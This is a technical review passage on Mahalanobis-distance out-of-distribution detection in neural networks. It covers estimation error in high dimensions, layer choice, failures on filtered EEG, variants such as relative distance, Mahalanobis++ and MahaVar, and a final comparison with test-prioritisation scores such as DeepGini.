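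Class means still improve detection in some cases. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the version with class means detected images from the DeepFool attack with an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 73.5% for the single Gaussian. When tuning and testing used different kinds of unfamiliar images, neither version was consistently better. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuned on LSUN and tested on SVHN, the version with class means scored 97.9% and the single Gaussian 78.8%. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, the single Gaussian scored 76.7% and the version with class means 43.4%.

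### Many dimensions and few traces

If most of the score comes from directions with small variance, errors in those variances should greatly affect the score. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc studied these errors in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022), using simulated data that met every other requirement. They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian, with uncorrelated variables of variance 1, and fitted the mean and covariance matrix to the training points alone.

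With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, the test points lay much farther from the fitted mean than the training points did. This is what theory predicts. With n training points in d dimensions, the average squared distance is d for the training points but about

d · n / (n − d − 2)

for new ones. Here that is 2,000 for training points and about 3,340 for new ones, which correspond to distances of about 45 and 58. With 20,000 training points, the distance for new points falls to about 47. A threshold set on training distances would therefore reject nearly all familiar inputs, and an operator needs separate data to set it.

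A higher distance for all new inputs would not by itself harm the ranking, so Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated unfamiliar points by shifting the Gaussian's mean by 8. They concluded that the distance could not distinguish these points from familiar test points when there were 5,000 training points. They measured the separation with Welch's t, which is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. It rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000.

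These figures suggest instead that most of the difficulty in this simulation came from the number of dimensions. Welch's t grows with the number of test points, which increased along with the training set. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the groups rose only from about 0.78 to 0.97, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 71% and 75% if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Even the exact covariance matrix would give only about 76%, because a shift of 8 adds 64 to a squared distance that already varies by about 63 from one familiar point to the next. Estimation error therefore lowered AUROC by about five points.

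Estimation error did far more damage in another simulation, which had two classes of 1,000 training points each. In 2,000 dimensions, the tied distance had an AUROC of about 50%, while the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. This is an extreme case, because 2,000 points are too few for the pooled covariance matrix to have an inverse. With 10,000 points per class, the tied distance did almost as well as the local outlier factor.

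Maciejewski and colleagues then compared the versions on two real networks, a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. They included a version that uses each activation's variance but ignores correlations. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Euclidean | Variances only | Tied | Per-class | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
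| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% | 73.4% |

No version was best throughout, and neither version with a full covariance matrix was best in any row. The tied distance did worst when the unfamiliar images came from the other CIFAR set, which has new classes but a similar style. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, similarly describes the distance as usually good at detecting changes of context and poor at detecting new kinds of content. This could be because the score depends mainly on directions that do little to distinguish classes.

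Lack of data doesn't fully explain the tied version's weakness. In the CIFAR-10 network, the gap between training and test distances, measured by Welch's t, was as small for the tied distance as for the Euclidean distance, and more than four times as large for the per-class distance. Pooling had removed most of the excess error, yet the tied distance was still nine points behind the Euclidean distance on CIFAR-100 images. Maciejewski and colleagues trained only one network per data set, so small differences in the table may not hold for other networks.

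### No single best layer

The softmax argument for Gaussian classes applies only to the last hidden layer, which makes that layer the natural place to compute the distance. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested this choice on chest X-rays by computing the distance after every operation in the network, with a separate covariance matrix for each class.

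Researchers trained a ResNet-18 to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, then added artificial marks to held-out scans. Using the Mahalanobis distance, they detected grey squares best in early layers and white rings best at a different depth. Layer weights chosen for one mark made the other harder to detect.

For a more realistic test, Anthony and Kamnitsas hand-labelled half of the frontal scans in CheXpert, a large public collection. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using scans without medical devices for training and scans with pacemakers as unfamiliar inputs. In a second test, they trained on men's scans and used women's scans as unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the average AUROC over five splits of the data.

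| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Women, ResNet-18 | Women, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Distance, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Distance, sum of layers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| The same without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Distance, best single layer | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

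At the last hidden layer, the distance was barely better than chance and slightly worse than the softmax probability. Including that layer in a sum over layers lowered the result. The figures for the best layer are upper limits, because Anthony and Kamnitsas chose that layer using the unfamiliar scans. The sum without the last hidden layer is a fairer comparison because it doesn't require choosing a best layer. It was 11 to 15 points better than the last hidden layer alone.

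In these results, detection was generally better on traces taken after a ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, than on traces taken just before it. This also counts against the Gaussian explanation, because traces after a ReLU have no negative values and so can't be strictly Gaussian.

Anthony and Kamnitsas propose using four detectors at different depths and giving a warning whenever any detector's score exceeds its threshold. With thresholds chosen to suit both tests, the four detectors achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They call this result an upper bound because an operator would not have the unfamiliar scans needed to set the thresholds.

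### How the traces spread in pretrained networks

In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) looked for a property of the traces other than Gaussianity that might explain where the distance works. They tested a large set of pretrained image networks, using a tied covariance, with ImageNet as the familiar data and five other collections as unfamiliar. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted between 25.3% and 45.7% of unfamiliar images across the 12 networks in their main comparison. More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detection, even when their accuracy was more than 10 points higher.

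Directions of small variance also mattered more in some networks than in others. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance using only the directions of largest variance or only those of smallest variance. One network, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best with mainly directions of small variance, as in Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet. Some networks needed only a few directions, while others needed most of them.

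They separate the squared distance into two factors: the squared Euclidean length of the deviation from the class mean, and an average of 1/variance over all directions, weighted by the share of the deviation in each. In the first section's example, with variance 1.9 along the band and 0.1 across it, (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared length of 8. The second factor is 1/1.9 for the first point and 1/0.1 for the second, so the squared distances are 4.21 and 80. The score can thus vary among familiar inputs because their deviations differ in length or direction.

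Mahalanobis distance tended to detect unfamiliar images better in networks where the product of two measurements on the familiar data was lower. The first measurement, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many directions the traces near a given trace spread into, based on how quickly the distances to its 50 nearest neighbours increase. The second is how steeply the variances within classes fall from the largest direction to the smallest, on a logarithmic scale. Janiak and colleagues interpret the result as a trade-off in which classes that spread in few directions locally must also be compact.

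The product could help an operator compare networks before any unfamiliar inputs are available. It is less convincing as an explanation, because when Janiak and colleagues rescaled the traces of a single network, the scaling selected by their rule as best usually had the highest product instead of the lowest. They acknowledge that a correlation across networks need not hold within one.

### Worse than chance on filtered brain recordings

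A detector can also fail by scoring unfamiliar inputs as more typical than familiar ones. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found a clear case in electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from scalp electrodes. They trained networks on two hospital collections, TUAB to recognise abnormal recordings and CAUEEG to diagnose dementia. They then distorted the test recordings in five ways, each at three settings, and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance, computed on the last hidden layer with a tied covariance, could distinguish them from the originals. The table gives the range of its AUROC over the three settings.

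| Distortion | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 54.8–65.4% | 54.4–64.0% |
| Channels in the wrong order | 58.3–77.5% | 60.4–79.9% |
| Different reference electrode | 78.6–85.1% | 84.5–92.5% |
| Low frequencies removed | 28.5–34.8% | 15.3–26.3% |
| High frequencies removed | 50.0–54.1% | 50.1–51.9% |

On the first three distortions, the Mahalanobis distance beat all four other classifier-based scores, including ODIN and the softmax probability, in 16 of 18 comparisons. The exceptions were two sampling rates on CAUEEG, where ASH, which removes part of the activations before scoring, did slightly better. But when the low frequencies were removed, the distance did far worse than chance, and its AUROC fell as the filter removed more of the signal.

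An AUROC of 15.3% means that in about 85% of pairs, the filtered recording was closer to a class mean than the original was. This is probably because removing slow waves made the activations vary less and drew them towards the centre. The score would have the same weakness even if each class were perfectly Gaussian. A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, but when a layer has many neurons, almost no familiar traces lie there. Reversing the score would help with this filter but would spoil detection of the other distortions.

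Bomatter and Gouk also trained generative models, which learn the distribution of the recordings themselves, and the results from one of them show a possible remedy. On TUAB, the likelihood from this model had an AUROC of only 1.6% for the strongest removal of high frequencies. A typicality score, which flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, reached 97.5% with the same model. The equivalent for the Mahalanobis distance would be to flag traces unusually close to a class mean, but they did not try this. Their best generative method, SITN, detected the removal of low frequencies with AUROCs of 60.4% to 89.9%.

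### Compressing the classes

Training can change the shape of the classes. Late in training, last-layer traces tend to shrink towards their class means, which researchers call neural collapse. CenterLoss encourages a similar effect by penalising the average squared distance between each trace and a learned centre for its class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar images better without CenterLoss, although more compact classes might seem easier to separate from unfamiliar inputs. Removing CenterLoss raised the average AUROC on three kinds of unfamiliar images from 93.7% to 94.8% and lowered classification accuracy from 93.4% to 93.1%.

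The evidence for this effect is weak because the comparison uses only one training run of each kind. Five runs with CenterLoss ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so a difference of 1.2 points could be due to chance. In the same experiments, leaving SVHN images out of the detector's training raised the average by 0.1 points, although the paper's text describes this as a decline.

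To compute the score in this comparison, Ray also feeds the Mahalanobis distance, a cosine similarity and the softmax uncertainty into a small network trained on 5,000 SVHN images and random noise to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The experiment therefore can't show whether CenterLoss harmed the distance, the cosine similarity or the softmax uncertainty. A plain Mahalanobis distance on a separate, less accurate network averaged only 67.9%.

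Ray suggests that CenterLoss narrows the gaps between classes, so that unfamiliar traces in those gaps get lower scores. But the paper also reports that the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5. The Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of that spread, so the gaps should have widened. For example, if two classes have means at −1.5 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint is at a distance of 1.5 from both, and cutting the standard deviation to one-third raises this to 4.5. Compression can harm detection if it also pulls unfamiliar traces into the clusters, as when Li and colleagues' classifier placed dogs among the cats, but Ray did not measure whether this happened.

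### Is the minimum distance an optimal test?

Ray's paper also contains a theorem stating that the distance to the nearest class mean is the best possible score. It assumes Gaussian classes with a common covariance matrix and unfamiliar inputs that are spread evenly over the region of interest. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the test that catches the most unfamiliar inputs for a given rate of false alarms is the one that ranks traces by the ratio of the two densities. If the density of unfamiliar inputs is constant, this means ranking by the density of familiar ones, which is

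p(z) = constant × sum over classes c of π_c exp(−½ D_c²)

where π_c is the share of class c and D_c is the Mahalanobis distance to its mean.

According to the theorem, ranking by the smallest D_c gives the same order, which is correct for a single class. For C classes, the proof shows only that, up to a constant, log p(z) lies within a band of width log C around −½ times the smallest squared distance, so two traces can both satisfy this bound and still be ranked in the wrong order.

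A counterexample needs only two equally common classes in one dimension, with variance 1 and means at −1.5 and 1.5. The point 2.9 is 1.4 from the nearest mean, while 0 is 1.5 from both, so the minimum distance ranks 2.9 as more typical. But both classes contribute to the density at 0:

p(0) = ½ (0.1295 + 0.1295) = 0.130

p(2.9) = ½ (0.1497 + 0.00002) = 0.075

The density at 0 is 1.7 times the density at 2.9, so the optimal test ranks 0 as more typical. A detector with a threshold of 1.45 on the minimum distance would flag 0 and accept 2.9. This contradicts the theorem, which states that the rule is optimal for every threshold.

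In this example, the practical disadvantage is small. Once the distance threshold reaches 1.5, the detector and the optimal test both accept everything between two outer limits. The two tests are therefore identical whenever they accept at least 93.3% of familiar inputs, which includes the usual 95%. The two rankings also nearly agree when equally common classes are far apart, because one class then accounts for almost all of the density at any trace.

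The minimum distance can misrank traces even when the classes are far apart, if one class is more common than the other. Suppose 90% of familiar inputs belong to one class and 10% to another far away. A trace one standard deviation from the rare class's mean has a density of 0.024, while a trace two standard deviations from the common class's mean has a density of 0.049. The minimum distance ranks the first trace as more familiar, although its density is lower.

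The theorem's assumptions are also hard to meet. Ray scales every trace to length 1, so the traces all lie on the surface of a sphere and can't follow a Gaussian that spreads in every direction. Unfamiliar inputs also aren't evenly spread in general. The filtered EEG recordings gathered near the class means, and looking for large distances would miss such inputs.

If the other assumptions do hold, the error for several classes is easy to correct. A detector that has already computed the distance to every class can use

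−log [sum over classes c of π_c exp(−½ D_c²)]

as its score, which gives exactly the density ranking. With per-class covariance matrices, each term also has to be divided by the square root of the determinant of its class's matrix, because a wider class spreads the same probability over a larger volume.

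## 2021–2026: changes to the detection score and where it stands among detectors

Since 2021, researchers have tried to improve the Mahalanobis distance without retraining the network. Three of these changes keep the class means and tied covariance matrix of Lee and colleagues' original score. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, Mahalanobis++ rescales the activation traces before fitting, and MahaVar adds a term that measures how much the distances to different classes vary.

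### Subtracting a background Gaussian

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) studied unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes. A common test is to train a network on CIFAR-100 and have it detect images from CIFAR-10, which have the same style but show different things. On this test, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 74.9% when the network was trained from scratch.

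To find the cause, they split the squared distance into contributions from separate directions. In the 120 directions of largest variance, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than CIFAR-100 test images. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar average distances, but these directions contribute much of the total, and their random variation hides the difference in the first 120.

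Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the opposite, that the directions of small variance contribute most to detection. But their unfamiliar images were house numbers, which differ from the training photographs in style as well as content. Which directions matter therefore depends on the kind of unfamiliar input.

The relative Mahalanobis distance to class c is

RMD_c(x) = D_c(x)² − D₀(x)²

where D_c is the usual tied distance to the mean of class c, and D₀ is the distance to a single background Gaussian. To fit the background, one computes the mean and covariance matrix of all training traces, ignoring their classes. The score of a new input is its smallest RMD_c. Since D₀ is the same for every class, the nearest class doesn't change, and there are no settings to tune.

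Subtracting the background distance cancels the contribution of directions in which the classes don't differ. Suppose two equally common classes have variance 1 in every direction. In one direction, both classes have mean 0, so the background has the same mean and variance as they do, and a trace at 3 contributes 9 − 9 = 0. In another direction, the class means are −3 and 3, so the background has mean 0 and variance 10, and a trace at 6 contributes 9 − 3.6 = 5.4. Ren and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which only one of many directions separated familiar from unfamiliar points. The AUROC was 83.1% for the plain distance and 100% for the relative distance.

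The relative distance is also a likelihood ratio, since for Gaussians −½ RMD_c equals the logarithm of the class density divided by the background density, apart from a constant. This partly answers the objection of Li and colleagues that a density alone can't show whether an input is more likely to come from another distribution. The answer is partial because the background is fitted to familiar inputs and only stands in for unfamiliar ones.

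The table gives AUROCs. CLINC is a set of requests to a digital assistant, some of which the assistant can't handle. The softmax score requires a trained classifier, so the table has no softmax entry for networks that were only pretrained.

| Network | Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
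| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional network, trained from scratch | DNA sequences | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC requests | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
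| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC requests | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The relative distance helped most with pretrained networks that had not yet learned the task. After fine-tuning, the plain distance was slightly better on three of the six tests, including both with the vision transformer. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't separate the classes, which leaves little to subtract. DNA sequences were an exception, with the relative distance reaching 72.0% on a fine-tuned BERT model and the plain distance only 55.9%.

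The DNA experiments also showed that the plain distance can get worse at detection as a network becomes more accurate. Its AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. With BERT, the plain distance briefly reached 77.5% early in fine-tuning, higher than the relative distance's final AUROC, but an operator without unfamiliar examples could not tell when to stop.

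Subtracting the background also helped when a more flexible density model replaced the Gaussians, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 76.1% to 78.3%. The two Gaussians still did better, at 81.0%, so using a more flexible density model did not remove the need for the subtraction.

### Scaling every trace to length one

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein addressed the problem that some networks give short traces small distances whether or not the input is familiar. If the traces of a class followed a Gaussian in many dimensions, their lengths would hardly vary, because each squared length would be close to the sum of the variances plus the squared length of the class mean. When Müller and Hein sampled traces from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, their lengths were close together, but those of the real traces varied far more, both within and between classes.

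Directly stretching the traces of unfamiliar images made the images easier to detect, and shrinking the traces made them harder to detect. This helps explain why the distance can miss plain black or single-colour images, which seem as if they should be easy to detect but often produce weak activations and therefore short traces.

The remedy is to divide each trace by its length:

f̂(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

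The method normalises every training trace, computes the class means and tied covariance matrix from the normalised traces, and normalises each new trace before scoring it. It does not change the network.

A small example with one class and two neurons shows the effect. Let the training traces be (1, 0), (9, 0), (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their mean is (4, 0), the variances are 9 and 8, and the covariance is 0. Two unfamiliar traces, (0, 1) and (0, 10), point in the same direction but differ in length. Their distances are

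(0, 1): √(16/9 + 1/8) = 1.38

(0, 10): √(16/9 + 100/8) = 3.78

The training trace (9, 0) has a distance of 1.67, so the short unfamiliar trace looks more familiar than an actual training example.

After normalisation, the training traces are (1, 0) twice, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The mean is (0.8, 0), and the variances are 0.04 and 0.32. Both unfamiliar traces become (0, 1), with a distance of

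√(0.64/0.04 + 1/0.32) = 4.37

while no training trace is farther out than 1.73. The score now detects both.

Normalisation also discards a trace's length, which can help detect unusual inputs. In the same example, a trace of (90, 0) is ten times as long as any in training, and its original distance is 28.7. After normalisation it becomes (1, 0), the same as two of the training traces, and its distance is 1.

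In real networks, normalisation also made the classes' variances more alike. Müller and Hein measured the average squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance. In SwinV2-B, it fell from 0.26 to 0.12, so a typical difference shrank from about 51% to 35%. False alarms also spread more evenly across classes. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the rejected 5% came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before normalisation and 728 after.

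The main experiment used five collections of unfamiliar images and 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. NINCO is one of the five collections, and its creators checked it by hand to remove images of objects from ImageNet's classes. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an image's trace to one of the closest training traces. ViM combines the logits with the part of a trace that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

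| Detector | All five collections | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Relative distance | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative distance, normalised traces | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |

Normalisation lowered the plain distance's miss rate in 41 of the 44 networks, by an average of 7.6 points. One unusual ResNet-50, on which the rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, accounts for more than a point of this average. For SwinV2-B, the rate fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Normalisation also improved detection of single-colour images and similar artificial inputs. The plain distance missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of the 17 kinds with SwinV2-B and in 14 with a vision transformer based on CLIP, while Mahalanobis++ missed fewer than 10% of every kind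 with both networks.

Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a carefully chosen mix of image alterations and regularisation. Their trace lengths already roughly matched a Gaussian's predictions. Normalisation raised their miss rates from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%, probably because it removed useful information. An operator could check for such a match beforehand, without unfamiliar inputs, by comparing real trace lengths with lengths simulated from the fitted Gaussians.

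In the same tests, the relative distance lowered a standard ResNet-50's miss rate on NINCO from 69.9% to 58.2% but raised its average over all five collections from 49.5% to 62.5%. The average over the other four therefore rose from about 44% to 64%. Larger ResNets showed the same pattern. A likely reason for the increase is that the subtraction also removes directions that would have revealed a change of style.

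### Using the distances to all classes

*MahaVar* starts from Mahalanobis++ and uses information that it discards. Mahalanobis++ keeps only the distance to the nearest class, but the researchers noticed a difference in the whole list of distances. A familiar image is usually close to one class and about equally far from all the others. An unfamiliar image tends to have no such clear favourite, so its distances vary less. The new score is

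S(x) = −min over c of D_c² + α · (variance over c of D_c²)

where the distances D_c come from normalised traces and a high S indicates a familiar input. For example, suppose there are ten classes and two inputs whose smallest squared distance is 20. The other nine are all 120 for the first input and all 50 for the second. The variances are 900 and 81. With α = 0.01, the scores are −11.0 and −19.2, although Mahalanobis++ would rate the two inputs as equally familiar.

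The theoretical argument for this term rests on neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. As the traces of each class shrink towards their mean, three other things tend to happen:

1. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and from one another, like the corners of a triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four.
2. The final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as its mean.
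3. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The argument depends only on traces shrinking toward their class means and on those means being equally spaced, and it allows traces to lie some distance from their means. If C class means are all K apart and a familiar trace lies exactly on its own class mean, one squared distance is 0 and the other C − 1 are K², so their variance is (C − 1)K⁴/C². If a trace is equally far from all the means, the variance of its squared distances is zero.

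However, the paper's main guarantee covers cases where the extra term isn't needed. The guarantee is that a familiar trace has higher variance than an unfamiliar one if the unfamiliar trace is nearly perpendicular to every class mean. With 1,000 fully collapsed classes, its cosine with each mean would have to be below about 0.03. The paper also proves that the smallest distance already ranks the two traces correctly under this condition.

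A second result covers any unfamiliar trace, but it assumes that familiar traces lie entirely in the space spanned by the class means. In the idealised geometry, the variance of the Euclidean distances is proportional to the share of a trace's squared length that lies in this space. The researchers found a higher average share for familiar images in all 22 combinations of network and data that had at least as many neurons as classes. The term therefore works somewhat like the relative distance, since both give more weight to directions in which the class means differ.

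The next table gives the AUROC averaged over five out-of-distribution datasets for the three ImageNet networks and over six for the CIFAR networks. SCALE enlarges the activations by a factor that depends on how concentrated they are, then computes a score from the logits.

| Training data and network | Softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | SCALE | Plain distance | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
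| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 80.5% | 90.4% | 66.5% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 79.6% | 85.8% | 63.6% | 87.1% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 81.0% | 83.8% | 68.6% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 91.8% | 86.6% | 88.1% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.7% | 78.4% | 81.4% | 66.9% | 82.8% | 83.8% |

MahaVar improved on Mahalanobis++ in every row, but by at most 1.2 points. The smallest gain, 0.3 points, came with ViT-B and CIFAR-10. ViT-B has only 768 neurons in its last hidden layer, while 1,000 equally spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions. These gains are averages, and some individual results fell. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, adding the variance lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 90.2% to 85.2%.

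The variance is useful only as a supplement, since it had an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet when used alone. It also needs many classes. With ResNet-50, the tuned weight α was zero when the variance came from the 100 nearest classes or fewer, and the gain appeared mainly with all 1,000.

They chose α using unfamiliar images from a validation set, so their results have the same problem as Lee and colleagues' tuned results. Dividing the variance by the smallest squared distance removes the need to tune α. This version reached 88.4% with ResNet-50, slightly better than the tuned score, but they tested it only on that network.

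It is unclear how much the covariance matrix contributes to these results, because the researchers' software adds 0.001 to every variance to keep the matrix invertible. A normalised trace has a length of 1, so the variances of ResNet-50's 2,048 activations add up to less than 1 and average less than 0.0005. The added constant is therefore larger than the average variance, which makes the distance closer to a Euclidean one. The Euclidean distance on normalised traces had an average AUROC of 87.4% on ImageNet, compared with 87.8% for Mahalanobis++. Most of the improvement over the plain distance in these tests thus seems to come from normalisation, not from the inverse covariance matrix.

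Results for ResNet-50 also depend heavily on the particular trained copy. Normalisation lowered its miss rate from 83.9% to 45.1% in *MahaVar* but raised it from 49.5% to 52.0% in *Mahalanobis++*. Both papers used the same five out-of-distribution datasets, so the difference probably comes from the networks' weights and the details of the covariance estimate.

### Against softmax and nearest-neighbour detectors

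Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025, revised 2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used four small-image datasets and five random seeds for both networks, and varied the training method for VGG-13.

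They sorted the unfamiliar collections into near, middle and far groups by how much their images differed from the training data, as measured with CLIP, a separate model of images and text. They then used statistical tests to identify the top groups of detectors, those indistinguishable from the winner. The table lists detectors that appeared often in these top groups.

| Inputs to detect | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
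|---|---|---|
| The network's own errors | softmax-based scores | softmax-based scores |
| Near | highest logit, energy | no clear winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | residual, ViM |

The energy score combines all the logits. CTM uses the angle between a trace and the class means, and fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training traces. Reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of a trace lies outside the main directions of the training data.

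Softmax-based scores were best at finding a network's own mistakes, for both kinds of network. For unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes, scores computed from the logits did well on the convolutional network. Scores based on the geometry of the traces became more competitive as the inputs grew less similar to those classes.

Normalisation helped the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the vision transformer, but Mahalanobis++ rarely reached a top group. In a separate test on ImageNet, however, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the plain distance was best in 6%. The distance therefore ranks highest on large image sets with many classes, provided that the traces are normalised.

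The success of residual scores on the vision transformer fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding, because these scores also depend on directions in which the training data vary little. On the convolutional network, by contrast, keeping only the main directions of the traces improved the plain distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, though not enough to put it in a top group.

The case for nearest neighbours is harder to assess. They had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10 in *MahaVar*, and the researchers suggest that methods that assume no fixed shape for the data may work better when there are few classes. They were beaten on the larger datasets, but the comparison was not quite fair because the detector searched a random 1% of the training images, which for CIFAR-100 is about five per class. In *Mahalanobis++*, nearest neighbours had an average miss rate of 50.9% on CIFAR-100 over eight networks, against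 44.1% for Mahalanobis++. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested NNGuide but not the plain nearest-neighbour distance.

They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a network from eight measurements of neural collapse on its training data. A model fitted on VGG-13 networks produced shortlists of about eight detectors for ResNet-18 networks, which were not used to fit it. The average gap between the best detector on each shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for CTM, the best single detector to use everywhere.

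This overstates the practical benefit, because an operator would still have to pick one of the eight without knowing which was best. Random shortlists of the same size also beat CTM. For the middle group, the gap was 3.56 for CTM, 1.38 for random shortlists and 0.88 for predicted ones, so most of the improvement came from having eight candidates. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

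### The newer scores and software testing

The testing papers from 2026 mentioned earlier still use per-class MDSA, although this doesn't rule out that other testers have tried the newer scores.

Testers could adopt the changes with little extra code. Single-Gaussian MDSA is already the background distance D₀, so subtracting its square from the squared per-class score would give a version of the relative distance. If each class has its own covariance matrix, a full likelihood ratio would also need a correction for how widely each class spreads. Normalisation doesn't need classes, unlike the relative distance and MahaVar.

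Normalisation could make per-class MDSA more sensitive to estimation errors. If the traces of a class all point in nearly the same direction, scaling them to length one leaves almost no variance along that direction. Unlike a tied covariance matrix, a per-class matrix gets no variance there from the other classes, so small estimation errors in that direction could dominate the score.

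## 2022–2026: how well the distance finds errors in test sets

Detection studies mostly measure whether the Mahalanobis distance can detect unfamiliar inputs, but a tester who can label only a few inputs wants to find errors. Weiss and Tonella measured how early misclassified inputs appear when a test set is ordered by per-class MDSA (PC-MDSA).

Their study began as a check of DeepGini, a score that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020. DeepGini uses only the softmax probabilities p₁ to p_C of the C classes:

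DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_C²)

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability. Probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% give 0.12, while 50%, 30% and 20% give 0.62.

### Results on four datasets

Weiss and Tonella compared 39 ways of ordering test inputs on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, and IMDB film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They trained 100 networks for each dataset and tested each network on a clean test set and on a larger one that also contained corrupted inputs. The corruptions imitate ordinary damage, such as noise and blur in images or typing errors and wrong autocorrections in reviews.

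The table gives the average APFD. A random order scores about 50%. PC-MMDSA is the version that fits several clusters within each class.

| Test set | PC-MMDSA | PC-MDSA | DSA | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 79.9% | 89.9% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, with corrupted inputs | 66.3% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 87.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 56.2% | 64.3% | 76.7% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with corrupted inputs | 63.9% | 64.3% | 71.5% | 72.4% |
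| CIFAR-10, clean | 51.4% | 56.1% | 61.2% | 70.9% |
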